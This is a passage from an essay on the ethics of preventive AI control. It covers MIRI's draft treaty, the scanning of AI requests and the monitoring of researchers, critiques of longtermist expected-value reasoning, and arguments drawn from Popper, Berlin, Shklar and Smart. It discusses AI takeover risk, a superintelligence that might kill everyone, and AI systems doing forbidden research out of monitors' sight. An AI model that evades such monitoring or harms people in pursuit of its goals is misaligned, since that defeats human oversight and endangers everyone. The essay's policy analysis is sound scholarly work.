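Those automatic checks could reach far more people than a lie detector or a sting. Software would scan users' requests and the AI's answers on monitored chips to find out whether anyone was using AI for forbidden research. The scanning could give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant clusters, so it would include messages from people who had never studied computer science. Many AI companies already scan messages for prohibited uses, but under a treaty an outside authority would also need proof that the scanning was complete.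 People could avoid being scanned by not using AI, while Bostrom's tag wearers could not opt out of monitoring, but avoiding AI becomes less realistic as more work depends on it.

### When AI does the research

All the estimates of how many researchers to watch assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. Interviews and resident auditors would then reveal less, because a secret project would need chips but few or no human experts.

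This would make control less oppressive in one respect, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring scientists. But AI systems are easy to copy, and some smaller ones run on consumer hardware. If one of those became good enough to do prohibited research, governments would again have to consider watching home computers, even if every human scientist obeyed the ban. Scher would therefore also try to stop developers from creating or spreading AI that can do AI research, perhaps by limiting how much code they use in training. The longer governments wait, the more likely such systems will already be in circulation.

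### The danger of repression

Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also do harm by applying the rules badly. He says some of the mechanisms would need extremely careful implementation, but leaves the detailed design of safeguards to future work.

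Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers in each other's countries, and a researcher's home government might sit in to prevent misconduct. That could protect an American scientist from a foreign interrogator, but a Chinese scientist who had criticized the Communist Party might have to answer questions about colleagues and plans in front of the government most likely to punish them. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires member states to offer them asylum, but many of the people being monitored would not be whistleblowers, because they would have nothing to report.

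The MIRI team acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to centralize chips and track researchers, though it considers the present race toward superintelligence a greater authoritarian danger. It proposes limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries. The United States and China would share control at first, and each would rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies to watch the other.

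## The charge that preventing catastrophe has become a utopian end

People may accept chip inspectors, and perhaps even the questioning of scientists, if they think the danger is great enough. Several critics believe that some of the people most worried about human extinction measure the danger in a way that could justify almost anything. If so, preventing catastrophe has become the kind of supreme goal that Popper feared, even though its advocates seldom talk about an ideal society.

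### The arithmetic of future lives

The best-known of these critics is Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who worked at research centers on existential risk before turning against the field in 2019. Torres attacks longtermism, the view that people today have a very strong duty to protect and improve the distant future because so many people may live in it. Longtermists often compare choices by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

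Bostrom made such a comparison in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He put the number of future human lives at 10^16, even if nobody ever settles in space or lives as software. That is what a billion people at a time, each living a century, would add up to over a billion years. He then supposed that somebody lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected gain is

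10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres describes a similar calculation by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as a choice between two buttons. One button saves a million living people, and the other makes it very slightly more likely that 10^14 people will exist in the future. On these numbers the choice is a tie, and Torres hopes most readers would not need to toss a coin.

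The table shows how quickly a larger future outweighs the present:

| Future lives assumed | Expected gain from cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point | Cut in risk worth as much as 8 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Greaves and MacAskill) | 1 million lives | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10^16 (Bostrom, Earth only) | 100 million lives | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 10^52 (a 1 percent chance of Bostrom's 10^54 digital lives) | 10^44 lives | about 1 in 10^42 |

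Bostrom's imagined Panopticon might hold 800,000 innocent prisoners. The middle row implies that the system would be worth having if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 12.5 billion, even if each imprisonment were as bad as a death. Nobody could detect so small a change, so no evidence could show that governments had locked these people up for nothing. Bostrom does not make this calculation, and his case for surveillance doesn't need it, but an official who accepted his 2013 figures could make it.

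In a 2023 essay for the New Statesman, Torres argues that followers of utopian movements that turned violent believed in a future of enormous or infinite value and thought a good enough end could justify the means. Torres sees both beliefs in longtermism and asks what would be "off the table" for someone who believed that paradise was at stake. Torres's examples include Bostrom's willingness to consider preemptive force and an article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky said countries should be ready to attack data centers to stop advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war.

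In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper refuses to sacrifice one generation for later ones, so on his view the 10^16 future lives add nothing to the case. His warning about endless sacrifice applies too. After one generation has given up its freedom, more than 99.9999 percent of those future lives are still to come, so the next generation faces practically the same calculation. The parallel is imperfect, because Popper's utopians wanted to make later lives better, while longtermists want to make sure there are any. An AI that killed everyone would also kill the generation making the sacrifice.

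The calculation is weaker than it looks. Thorstad quotes Bostrom's figures in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, at the start of a series arguing that such estimates are inflated. One problem is that 10^16 people can exist only if humanity survives for about ten million centuries. Suppose every century is as dangerous as Ord thinks this one is, with a one-in-six chance of disaster. Humanity could then expect about six more centuries, containing about six billion lives at Bostrom's rate. The same tiny cut in this century's risk would then gain about 60 expected lives instead of 100 million.

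The risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century, and stay there, to restore the larger number. Ord does want humanity to reduce the risk to a minimum first, a condition he calls existential security. But the case for accepting almost any sacrifice for safety then depends on a forecast that humanity will become almost perfectly safe and remain so for hundreds of millions of years, and Popper would have questioned how anyone could know that.

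Large numbers can also count against coercion. If worldwide surveillance raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by a millionth of a percentage point, and such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, the same calculation would give an expected loss of 100 million lives. Expected-value reasoning therefore does not inherently favor police states. But its results depend on probabilities far too small to measure, so whoever chooses those probabilities has a great deal of influence.

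### Who speaks for humanity

Cremer and Kemp worked at two of the field's main research centers, in Oxford and Cambridge, when they first published their criticism. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists hope that technology will turn people into something better than human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermists think the effects of a choice on the distant future can outweigh its effects on people alive today.

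Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold these beliefs, while everyone would have to live with the policies. They do not claim that the beliefs are false. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers said they judged actions by their consequences, and total utilitarians are only some of that group. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 percent of the 760 who answered were men. Cremer and Kemp think it highly risky to give such a small and unusual group special influence over the fate of the species.

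They also question Ord's hope that humanity can first reach safety and then take its time to decide what future it wants. People can't tell whether they are safe until they have decided which futures count as disasters. Almost everyone would count extinction as a disaster, but people would disagree about a world that gave up most new technology. A transhumanist would consider that a disaster, while someone else might welcome it.

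As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss these risks and ordinary people to approve policies before governments adopt them. They think it very unlikely that a varied group of citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in the odds of an intergalactic civilization. That seems right, but a frightened public might still vote for surveillance, as Bostrom expects it would after the loss of a few cities. Cremer and Kemp answer that mass panic is a myth and that the people in charge are more likely to panic. Even so, a majority vote would do little to protect an unpopular minority, and the AI researchers whom a treaty would put under surveillance might well be one.

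*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) is concerned more with the word "security" than with anyone's private vision of the future. It replies to Sears (2020), who proposed a security policy for humankind as a whole, based on mutual restraint and resilience, that states and global institutions would carry out. Sears borrowed from securitization theory and applied it to humanity. The theory describes how leaders move an issue out of ordinary politics by declaring that a threat endangers the existence of something valuable, usually the nation, and that only exceptional measures can save it.

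Hobson and Corry doubt that the substitution is so simple. A nation usually has a government that can claim to speak for it, but humanity has none, so some powerful group will have to appoint itself. They fear that the result would be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity" and that a "global security elite" would carry existing inequalities between countries into the new system. They also point out that a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. A government can end exceptional measures against a threat when the threat is gone, but it may always have a reason to continue them if they are aimed at everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible.

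MIRI's draft treaty makes this worry concrete, because only two governments would vote on limits meant to protect everybody. But a common interest can be real even when powerful states exploit it. An AI takeover would kill Brazilians and Americans alike. Hobson and Corry don't deny this, but they argue that agreeing about the danger doesn't settle who may police others.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Torres grew up among Christians who thought Bill Clinton was the Antichrist, and later came to see longtermism as a secular religion. Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, thinks the Antichrist may be coming and that people who warn of catastrophe are helping him. Thiel gave four private lectures on this in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom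 and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science.

Thiel's theology contains a political argument that readers can assess without believing in the Antichrist. He often discusses two novels, by Vladimir Solovyov (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson (1907), in which a charming leader comes to rule the world. According to The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he thinks neither novel explains convincingly why people would submit, and that fear of AI, nuclear war and environmental disaster now provides the reason. If people constantly hear about Armageddon, and "one-world governance" is the usual answer, they may willingly hand over power in return for what the Bible calls "peace and safety". He compares the resulting state to an East Germany that nobody could leave.

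Caplan had made much the same argument in secular terms, and it is reasonable, but Thiel applies it carelessly. Bostrom regards a permanent end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, so he is hard to describe as an opponent of science, and Yudkowsky campaigns against superintelligence, not against research in general. Thiel's fear of stagnation also makes it hard for him to give up AI. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of his views on an effective altruism forum, reports that he considers AI the only promising technology for avoiding a stagnant world.

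Thiel's business interests have attracted more attention than his reasoning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel. In a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the Antichrist wouldn't use the tools Thiel was building. Thiel said he obviously didn't think that was what he was doing. The New World fairly describes this answer as missing the point. None of this refutes Thiel, since a person with a motive for making an argument may still be right. Lichtenberg's more serious objection is that once regulators are described as servants of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular regulation is any good.

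Thiel's own charge can also be made against him, because fighting a supreme evil can excuse bad means as easily as pursuing a supreme good can. Reason reports that in the lectures he spoke approvingly of an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse.

### The hidden utopia

These writers make three accusations that call for different answers. One is that talk of preventing disaster conceals a plan for a technological paradise. The best evidence for it is Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of "Earth-originating intelligent life". CAPAS, a center at Heidelberg University that studies ideas of apocalypse, points out that political movements that block a techno-utopia would seem to count as existential risks under this definition. Bostrom also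 treats technological stagnation as a catastrophe, which Cremer and Kemp criticize and which further supports the accusation.

Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia* put Torres's accusation to Anders Sandberg, a longtermist and transhumanist who worked with Bostrom at Oxford. Sandberg said he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He considered calculations about vast populations mainly an academic exercise, and said that longtermists constantly debate the paradoxes of near-infinite value. Torres compares longtermism with Nazism and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China. Sandberg replied that the search for social justice had led to the Gulag, but that this did not discredit justice. He wants critics to look at what people actually propose. Torres had conceded in Current Affairs that some longtermists accept limits on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future.

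Sandberg's assurance about violence is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's call for strikes on data centers, unless military enforcement of a ban doesn't count as violence. But Yudkowsky's position does not depend on a utopia either. Farsight quotes Torres's reconstruction of it, in which a nuclear war that killed five billion people would leave three billion to rebuild and perhaps create a paradise. Someone who expects AI to kill all eight billion could prefer that war even without the prospect of a paradise.

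Many people who want AI restricted are not longtermists. Cremer and Kemp, for example, criticize Ord for recommending research on safe AGI rather than a moratorium, and they ask why the field so rarely considers stopping dangerous technologies. Pope Leo XIV, who presumably does not share the longtermist hope for 10^54 digital minds, is open to regulating AI. According to Lichtenberg, Thiel now treats him as an unwitting helper of the Antichrist for that reason. Angus (2026), in *Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist*, attacks Thiel but also complains that nobody in authority acted when leading experts warned of extinction in 2023.

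A techno-utopian goal also gives people a reason to build advanced AI, or at least not to ban it forever, so a hidden utopian goal poorly explains why anyone wants a ban. The accusation holds against few arguments other than those that justify present coercion by counting posthuman lives.

### Safety as the absolute goal

Another accusation is that, even without a secret plan, preventing catastrophe may begin as one aim among several and end by overriding the rest. Thiel expresses this fear when he quotes the promise of "peace and safety". According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom once argued that if a country refused international controls on a technology that could destroy all life, its decision alone to develop the technology would have to count as aggression. Other states might then be justified in violating its sovereignty before it had attacked anyone.

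The usual reply is that people accused of putting safety above everything else often fear tyranny too. Sandberg told Farsight that he wants to prevent stable totalitarianism as well as extinction, because both would rule out good lives that people might otherwise lead. Bostrom has also warned about permanent surveillance states. Anyone who fears both outcomes has to weigh one risk against the other and can't simply maximize control.

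This reply mainly protects people against lasting tyranny. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorts dangers by how many people they affect and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal". His example of a global but endurable danger is the thinning of the ozone layer, and a world dictatorship that collapsed after fifty years would presumably fall in the same category. In a passage that Torres quotes in Current Affairs, Bostrom calls even the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". If all eight billion people now alive lost everything that made their lives worth living, that would still be a smaller loss, based on the 10^16 figure, than an increase of one in a million in the risk of extinction.

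The accusation is sound against people who argue from astronomical numbers without accepting any other limit, and against anyone who thinks survival must come first whatever that requires. It fails against people who give survival great weight but still refuse to do some things for it. Cremer and Kemp belong to this group, since they want dangerous technologies stopped but would let citizens reject the means. Most governments probably belong to it too, though they may abandon their limits when frightened.

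### Totalitarian means for any goal

The remaining accusation extends Hayek's argument about concentrated power to say that some kinds of control are totalitarian whatever their purpose. A state that watches everyone and decides which questions scientists may ask has the same powers whether its leaders hope to colonize other galaxies or only want humanity to survive.

Cremer and Kemp support the charge with the example of nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack, and to build up secrecy that made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer. They also report little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. In their view, the main creators of catastrophic hazards are often the states, armies and technology companies that run the surveillance,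 so a system for watching everyone might be controlled by the most dangerous people.

Defenders of preventive control can answer that it need not be total. Governments already license nuclear plants and inspect laboratories without becoming totalitarian. Defenders can also say that refusing all control risks tyranny too, since whoever builds the most powerful AI could end up ruling everyone else. Both answers are correct, but they work only for particular measures, so a defender has to show that a given system monitors few people, follows published rules, and is overseen by somebody who can switch it off.

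This version of the charge holds even when the intentions are good and the danger is real, but its force varies by proposal. It counts heavily against Bostrom's freedom tags and against a pivotal act by a single laboratory. It has considerable force against MIRI's plan to restrict research and keep track of researchers, and very little against a register of large chip clusters.

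## Whether preventing catastrophe differs from imposing an ideal

Critics treat survival as one more supreme goal. Defenders of preventive control answer that it is a different kind of goal, because pursuing an ideal means choosing one kind of society and ruling out all the others, while preventing a catastrophe rules out only a few outcomes. Catholics, socialists and libertarians want incompatible societies, but an AI that killed everybody would make all three impossible.

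If the defenders are right, much of Popper's case against utopian politics does not apply to them. A government that only wants to stop a machine from killing its citizens has no reason to suppress rival ideals, and need not care what its citizens think a good life is. But officials can stop listening to complaints whether they are trying to create an ideal society or prevent a disaster.

Popper and Berlin died in the 1990s, and neither wrote about superintelligence. Anyone who uses their ideas to argue for or against controls on AI is inferring from what they said about other dangers, mainly political violence and the nuclear bomb.

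### Popper's asymmetry

The philosophical basis for the distinction appears in two endnotes to Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Utilitarians had told governments to aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Popper thought they wrongly treated pain as a negative quantity of pleasure, so that enough pleasure could cancel it. In his view, a person who suffers makes a direct moral appeal for help, and there is no similar appeal to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also thought that one person's pleasure could not outweigh another's pain. He therefore wanted governments to seek the least avoidable suffering for all, and to distribute unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, as equally as possible.

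Negative utilitarianism is the current name for the view that reducing suffering has priority over increasing happiness. Popper's own position was less strict. He called minimizing suffering one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one", and added tolerance towards everybody who is not intolerant and the fight against tyranny. Fighting tyranny meant protecting people through laws and institutions, since rulers may not stay benevolent. He also granted that rational argument could not completely settle whether suffering and happiness are asymmetrical.

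He also had a political reason for the asymmetry. He thought the instruction to maximize happiness was likely to produce a benevolent dictatorship, because a ruler who thinks he knows what makes people happy has a reason to arrange their lives for them. A ruler who only wants to relieve pain can stop intervening once it is relieved.

*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* raises the objection that anyone who names an evil also names an ideal, a world without it. It also offers Popper a partial answer. A doctor can want to end great pain without aiming at great joy, because there is a state in between where the patient isn't in pain. This answer applies quite well to AI. People who want to stop a machine from killing everyone want the human race to survive, but they need not also hope that it will become immortal or settle other galaxies.

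### Berlin's desperate cases

Berlin allowed for coercion in his 1988 speech *On the pursuit of the ideal*. Just before that, he quoted the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked in 1848 whether living people should serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, so that others can someday dance on the floor above. Herzen thought an infinitely remote goal was a deception and that a real goal had to be closer, like a laborer's wage.

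As Maden (2023) quotes him in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*, Berlin believed that the only certain thing about a distant ideal is the sacrifice people make for it. He allowed that coercion for short-term goals may be justified "if men's plight is desperate enough and truly requires such measures", but he called mass killing for distant goals a cruel mockery.

So the goal must be near, people must already be in a desperate situation, and milder measures must be insufficient. A government that forcibly stopped a single training run because its inspectors expected the resulting AI to kill people within months could plausibly claim to meet all three conditions. A decades-long ban would have more trouble meeting the first, even though it would protect living people every day. It would also be hard to show that milder measures were insufficient, since some writers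 believe stronger defenses could do much of what central control is meant to do.

In the same speech, Berlin recommended maintaining a precarious equilibrium that prevents desperate situations from arising. Defenders of preventive control can use this to argue for introducing mild measures early, but not for building Bostrom's surveillance system in advance, because Berlin excused drastic measures only once people's plight had become desperate.

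### Shklar's worst evil

Judith Shklar (1928–1992), a Riga-born political theorist who taught at Harvard, based a theory of politics on avoiding the worst. She called it the liberalism of fear. Kaufmann writes in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* that she began with a *summum malum*, or greatest evil, whereas other liberals began with an ideal. That evil is cruelty and the fear it inspires, which everyone knows and would avoid if they could. A profile on the history website Bunk quotes her remark that liberal democracy then becomes "more a recipe for survival than a project for the perfectibility of mankind".

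Shklar thought people could agree on what to escape without agreeing on how to live, which is a good statement of the distinction that defenders of preventive control draw. But she had fled Europe as a child, and she worried most about a different evil, what soldiers, policemen and secret agents do to weaker people. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* suggests that she would have preferred indexes of cruelty to indexes of economic freedom.

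Shklar defined cruelty as the deliberate infliction of pain, mainly physical and secondarily emotional. This definition would exclude an AI that killed everybody as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, but it might well cover a police force that knowingly jailed a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Her theory would most clearly support measures to stop a despot from using AI against a population. She would probably have feared worldwide surveillance, whatever its purpose.

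### Popper and the bomb

Popper supported using force to stop the spread of a technology that could destroy humanity. In April 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union collapsed, he told *Der Spiegel* that nothing was more important at that moment than preventing the spread of nuclear bombs. He wanted civilized countries to form a kind of task force against Saddam Hussein and any other dictator who tried to make them. "We must wage wars for peace," he said, though in the least terrible form. When the interviewers compared him to a Pentagon strategist, he replied that the survival of mankind was at stake. The interview appears in *All Life is Problem Solving* (2001).

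Here Popper himself supports preventive control, calling for force against governments that had not yet used a nuclear weapon, including some that did not yet have one. A supporter of MIRI's treaty could reasonably argue that the same reasoning covers an unauthorized superintelligence project.

The analogy has limits. Nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities, so nobody had to be persuaded that they worked. Popper also wanted to act against armed governments, and he did not suggest watching whole populations. Later in the interview he blamed environmental disasters largely on population growth, but he rejected government directives on births, like China's, and recommended education instead. In a lecture in the same book he called freedom from despotism the most important political value. His views support inspecting or even attacking a weapons plant much more than they support making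 everyone wear a freedom tag.

Even Popper could misjudge a danger. He told *Der Spiegel* that 36 of Andrei Sakharov's giant hydrogen bombs had reached Cuba in 1962. The Soviet warheads for medium-range missiles in Cuba had yields of about one megaton, about a fiftieth of what the giant bomb produced in its test. He then suggested that the ozone hole might have nothing to do with modern industry, although the evidence that it did was already strong and governments had agreed five years earlier to restrict the chemicals that cause it.

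### Counting only the living

Torres's complaint about enormous numbers of future people does not touch a defender who leaves those people out. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper wrote that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and supposing a 1 percent chance that AI will kill them all, the expected number of deaths is

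0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1 percent chance of AI killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, about as many as died in the Second World War. A measure that halved the risk would save 40 million lives on average. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and Yudkowsky's estimate is far higher. Popper never made such a calculation, but it is probably the best argument for preventing an AI catastrophe that his principles allow. It requires no picture of a better society, and the people the measure would protect are the same people who would bear its burdens.

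Counting this way also restricts what governments may do. Suppose a control lowers everyone's risk of death by *d*, and living under it costs each person a fraction *f* of the value of their remaining life. The benefit is 8 billion × *d* and the cost is 8 billion × *f*. The population cancels out, so the control is worth having only if

*d* > *f*

People alive today have very roughly 40 more years to live on average, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about five months of life to a typical person. Anyone who would give up more than five months to avoid wearing a freedom tag for the rest of their life should refuse the tag, even if it were certain to eliminate the risk. At a 10 percent risk, the figure would be four years, and many more people might accept the tag.

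Narrow controls are much easier to justify. Even if close government monitoring were as bad for each of 50,000 AI researchers as dying, it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 1 in 160,000. But the researchers would carry a burden for everybody else, so by Popper's rule about sharing unavoidable suffering, governments should at least compensate them and limit the monitoring as far as they can.

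Advanced AI might also save people who are alive today. About 60 million people die every year. If AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to 6 million avoidable deaths. A ban of a little over 13 years would lead to about 80 million, as many as the expected number of lives it would save by removing a 1 percent risk of extinction. Popper named disease among the concrete evils that governments should fight, so he could not have ignored these deaths. MIRI's draft treaty would reduce their number by letting work on drug discovery continue. A higher estimate of the danger would justify a longer ban, but a defender who counts only present lives must still weigh the deaths that delay would cause.

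### An evil nobody has seen

Popper was confident that people can agree about evils because those who suffer from them can testify. Sufferers can confirm that an evil is real and later say whether a remedy has worked. Nobody can give such testimony about an AI that kills everyone. The 80 million deaths are also only an average, combining a 1% chance that everyone dies with a 99% chance that nobody does. If nobody died, the controls would seem to have been unnecessary.

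Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, but people disagree about whether AI is likely to cause it and whether a given treaty would prevent it. Popper's asymmetry concerns what is good and bad, so it can't settle those disagreements. His argument with *Der Spiegel* about the ozone hole was likewise about atmospheric chemistry, not about whether people wanted to keep the ozone layer.

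People disagree about which evils to address first. The commentary on Popper's lecture argues that any consensus from the mid-twentieth century has probably gone, and that the list of evils keeps changing. Many people now count bullying and sexual harassment among society's great problems, though few once did. The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a government whose citizens are dying of malaria might reasonably give superintelligence a lower priority than California does.

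Popper came to see that visible evils are an unreliable guide. In a 1993 interview about the war in Bosnia, *We Are in Danger of a Third World War*, he complained that whatever people do not see on television seems not to exist for them. His example was a nuclear explosion, "the kind of experience which cannot be had more than once". Yudkowsky likewise writes that the builders of a misaligned superintelligence would get no second try.

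This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for a catastrophe before believing in it, but it also removes one of Popper's safeguards. If governments may use force against evils that nobody has experienced, people need another way to tell real dangers from imaginary ones, and the quality of the forecasts matters a great deal.

### Remedies that people cannot undo

Popper's other safeguard was that reformers could correct their mistakes. In another note to *The Open Society*, he wrote that piecemeal engineering could still be bold and take on large problems. But he thought reformers should attempt nothing more complex than their experience had prepared them for. International inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, so inspecting large data centers would be a bold step based on fairly familiar methods. No government has comparable experience with software that watches 8 billion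 people.

Controls on AI also differ in how easily people could end them. The owner of a registered chip cluster could resume training larger models the day after a ban expired, although rebuilding closed factories would take years. A Panopticon would be harder to end because its opponents would have to organize under surveillance.

Defenders can fairly reply that extinction is the least reversible outcome. People can resume their work after a mistaken pause, but they may not survive the mistake of building a superintelligence. This is a strong argument for a pause, and it fits Popper's reliance on trial and error. But it assumes that someone will still be able to end the pause. If the institutions that enforce it become permanent, a mistaken pause may also be impossible to correct, and caution alone is no longer a reason to favor control.

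### Smart's painless weapon

The British philosopher R. N. (Ninian) Smart raised a more basic problem in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958). He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Without it, the people now alive will certainly suffer to some extent before they die, so using it would reduce suffering. On a strict reading of the principle, the ruler would have a duty to use it, which Smart thought everyone would call wicked.

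He found the same problem on a smaller scale. By this reasoning, a painless murder would benefit the victim, and even a slightly painful one might, because most people's future toothache and illness outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed in the back. Grief would be irrational, and the state could license the killing of children as long as this did not upset the balance of the population.

Smart's example is about a ruler, but it applies equally to a superintelligence that killed everyone in their sleep. A strict negative utilitarian would not object to such a system and might even want to help build it. Defenders therefore can't argue from suffering alone.

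Popper put tolerance and resistance to tyranny beside the principle about suffering, so he had an obvious reply: killing the whole human race looks like a supreme act of tyranny. Smart anticipated this. He argued that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that there is no long run after the weapon kills everyone. Even if Popper kept his other principles separate, they would conflict with the one about suffering, and Smart thought that anyone who took negative utilitarianism seriously would have to let that one override the others.

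Smart's reply works against someone who always puts reducing suffering first, but Popper never ranked his principles that way. A person may also think tyranny is wrong because no ruler has the right to dispose of other people's lives, whether or not it makes them miserable. On that view, the ruler would wrong everyone the weapon killed, even if they died painlessly.

Smart preferred to count the happiness the dead would have enjoyed. This explains why painless extinction is bad, but it creates a similar problem. If a government's only duty were to maximize happiness, it would have to kill everyone whenever it could replace them with happier beings, and some people expect that digital minds could be much happier than humans. Counting possible happiness also makes it hard to exclude the enormous future populations that longtermists rely on in their arguments.

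Appeals to humanity's lost potential have a related fault. People who make them have to say which future would have been worth having in order to say how much extinction would destroy, and this brings back a positive ideal. Popper's objection to making one generation suffer for the splendor of later ones then applies to them as much as it did to communists. A more modest appeal to the future doesn't need such an ideal. Popper told *Der Spiegel* that people should live so that their grandchildren have better lives than they do, and most parents care what happens to their children without having a theory of the destiny of the species.

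The defenders' best argument is probably that killing people who want to live wrongs them. This is true even if the killing is painless, and it doesn't depend on an ideal society. It also explains why the calculation for the living counted deaths.

An AI company would wrong the public by building a machine that it knew might kill them. A laboratory trying to prevent that would commit the same wrong if it carried out a pivotal act that might kill a billion people who had never agreed to the risk. The laboratory could say it had forecast that they would all die otherwise, but they would have had no chance to question that forecast.

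### When safety becomes a blueprint

A negative aim, such as ending suffering, can still require total control if people pursue it without limit. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a short essay on a website about utilitarianism, points out that piecemeal reforms could not end all suffering. Ending it would take a worldwide bioengineering project of unparalleled ambition, the kind of planning Popper rejected. The essay calls the policies of such a project no less "totalitarian" than those of communism or fascism, though far more compassionate.

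Something similar would happen if a government tried to remove every chance of an AI catastrophe. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 8 billion people with 40 years left to live on average:

| Cut in the risk of extinction | Expected deaths avoided | Worth to each person |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 0.1% | 72 million | 131 days of life |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 7.2 million | 13 days |
| From 0.01% to 0.001% | 720,000 | about 1.3 days |

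Each step in reducing the risk saves a tenth as many people as the one before, while the controls probably have to reach further, from large data centers to small laboratories and eventually to home computers. At some point the next step does people more harm than good. A government that insists on perfect safety will go past that point, and will need to control every machine and every researcher for as long as anyone might build a dangerous AI.

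Popper compared the fight against suffering to science, where researchers eliminate false theories but can never be certain they have found the true one. A government that treated danger the same way would keep removing the worst risks it could find, without expecting to remove them all or demanding the powers needed to do so.

### How much the asymmetry permits

Preventing a catastrophe differs from imposing an ideal, so a person can want to stop dangerous AI without being a utopian. Governments may treat the death of everyone alive as an evil without first agreeing on what human life is for, and they may act before it happens. If Popper's view of nuclear weapons carries over to AI, they may even use force against a particular project when nothing milder would work.

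The asymmetry between preventing catastrophe and imposing an ideal is a fairly good argument for a register of large chip clusters. It could also justify a temporary ban on the largest training runs, if the danger outweighs what people would lose from the delay. Restrictions on researchers are harder to justify, because they put a heavy burden on a few people for everyone's benefit and depend on officials' guesses about where research will lead.

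It gives little support to the freedom tag, which might be impossible to remove and, if the risk were 1 percent, would be worth at most five months of life to a typical wearer. It also does not support a pivotal act by a private laboratory, even one with no ideal to impose. Popper wanted institutions to protect people from tyranny so that they need not depend on the benevolence of those in power, and everyone outside the laboratory could depend only on its benevolence.

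## Militant democracy and the paradox of tolerance

The other main defence of preventive control is that a free society may protect itself. Tolerant people let their opponents speak, organize and run for office. If some of those opponents would abolish everyone else's freedom once they had the power, the tolerant may have to restrict them before they get it. On this view, an open society may also stop somebody from building an AI that could destroy it.

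### Popper's footnote

Popper argued in a note to chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that unlimited tolerance must lead to the disappearance of tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy the tolerant if nobody resists them. He called this the paradox of tolerance. The same note contains two related paradoxes, according to *Popper's Paradox of Democracy* (2012): total freedom lets the strong suppress the weak, and a majority may choose a tyrant. Popper barely discussed tolerance again, as Persuasion's *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant* points out.

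Popper set conditions on suppressing intolerance, though people often quote the paradox as permission to silence anyone intolerant. He thought suppression would be unwise as long as people could answer intolerant ideas with argument and public opinion kept them in check. But he claimed the right to use force if necessary, because the intolerant may refuse to argue, forbid their followers to listen, and teach them to answer arguments "by the use of their fists or pistols". *On the Paradox of Tolerance* criticizes both the far left and the far right for grossly abusing the passage. Popper's wording partly supports the broader reading, however, because he added that the law should treat incitement to intolerance as a crime, like incitement to murder. Such a law could punish speakers who had never used violence.

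Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and not because he thought majorities were wise. A party that would cancel elections threatens people's ability to do this, as does anyone who might use AI to make himself impossible to remove.

### Loewenstein, Rawls and Kelsen

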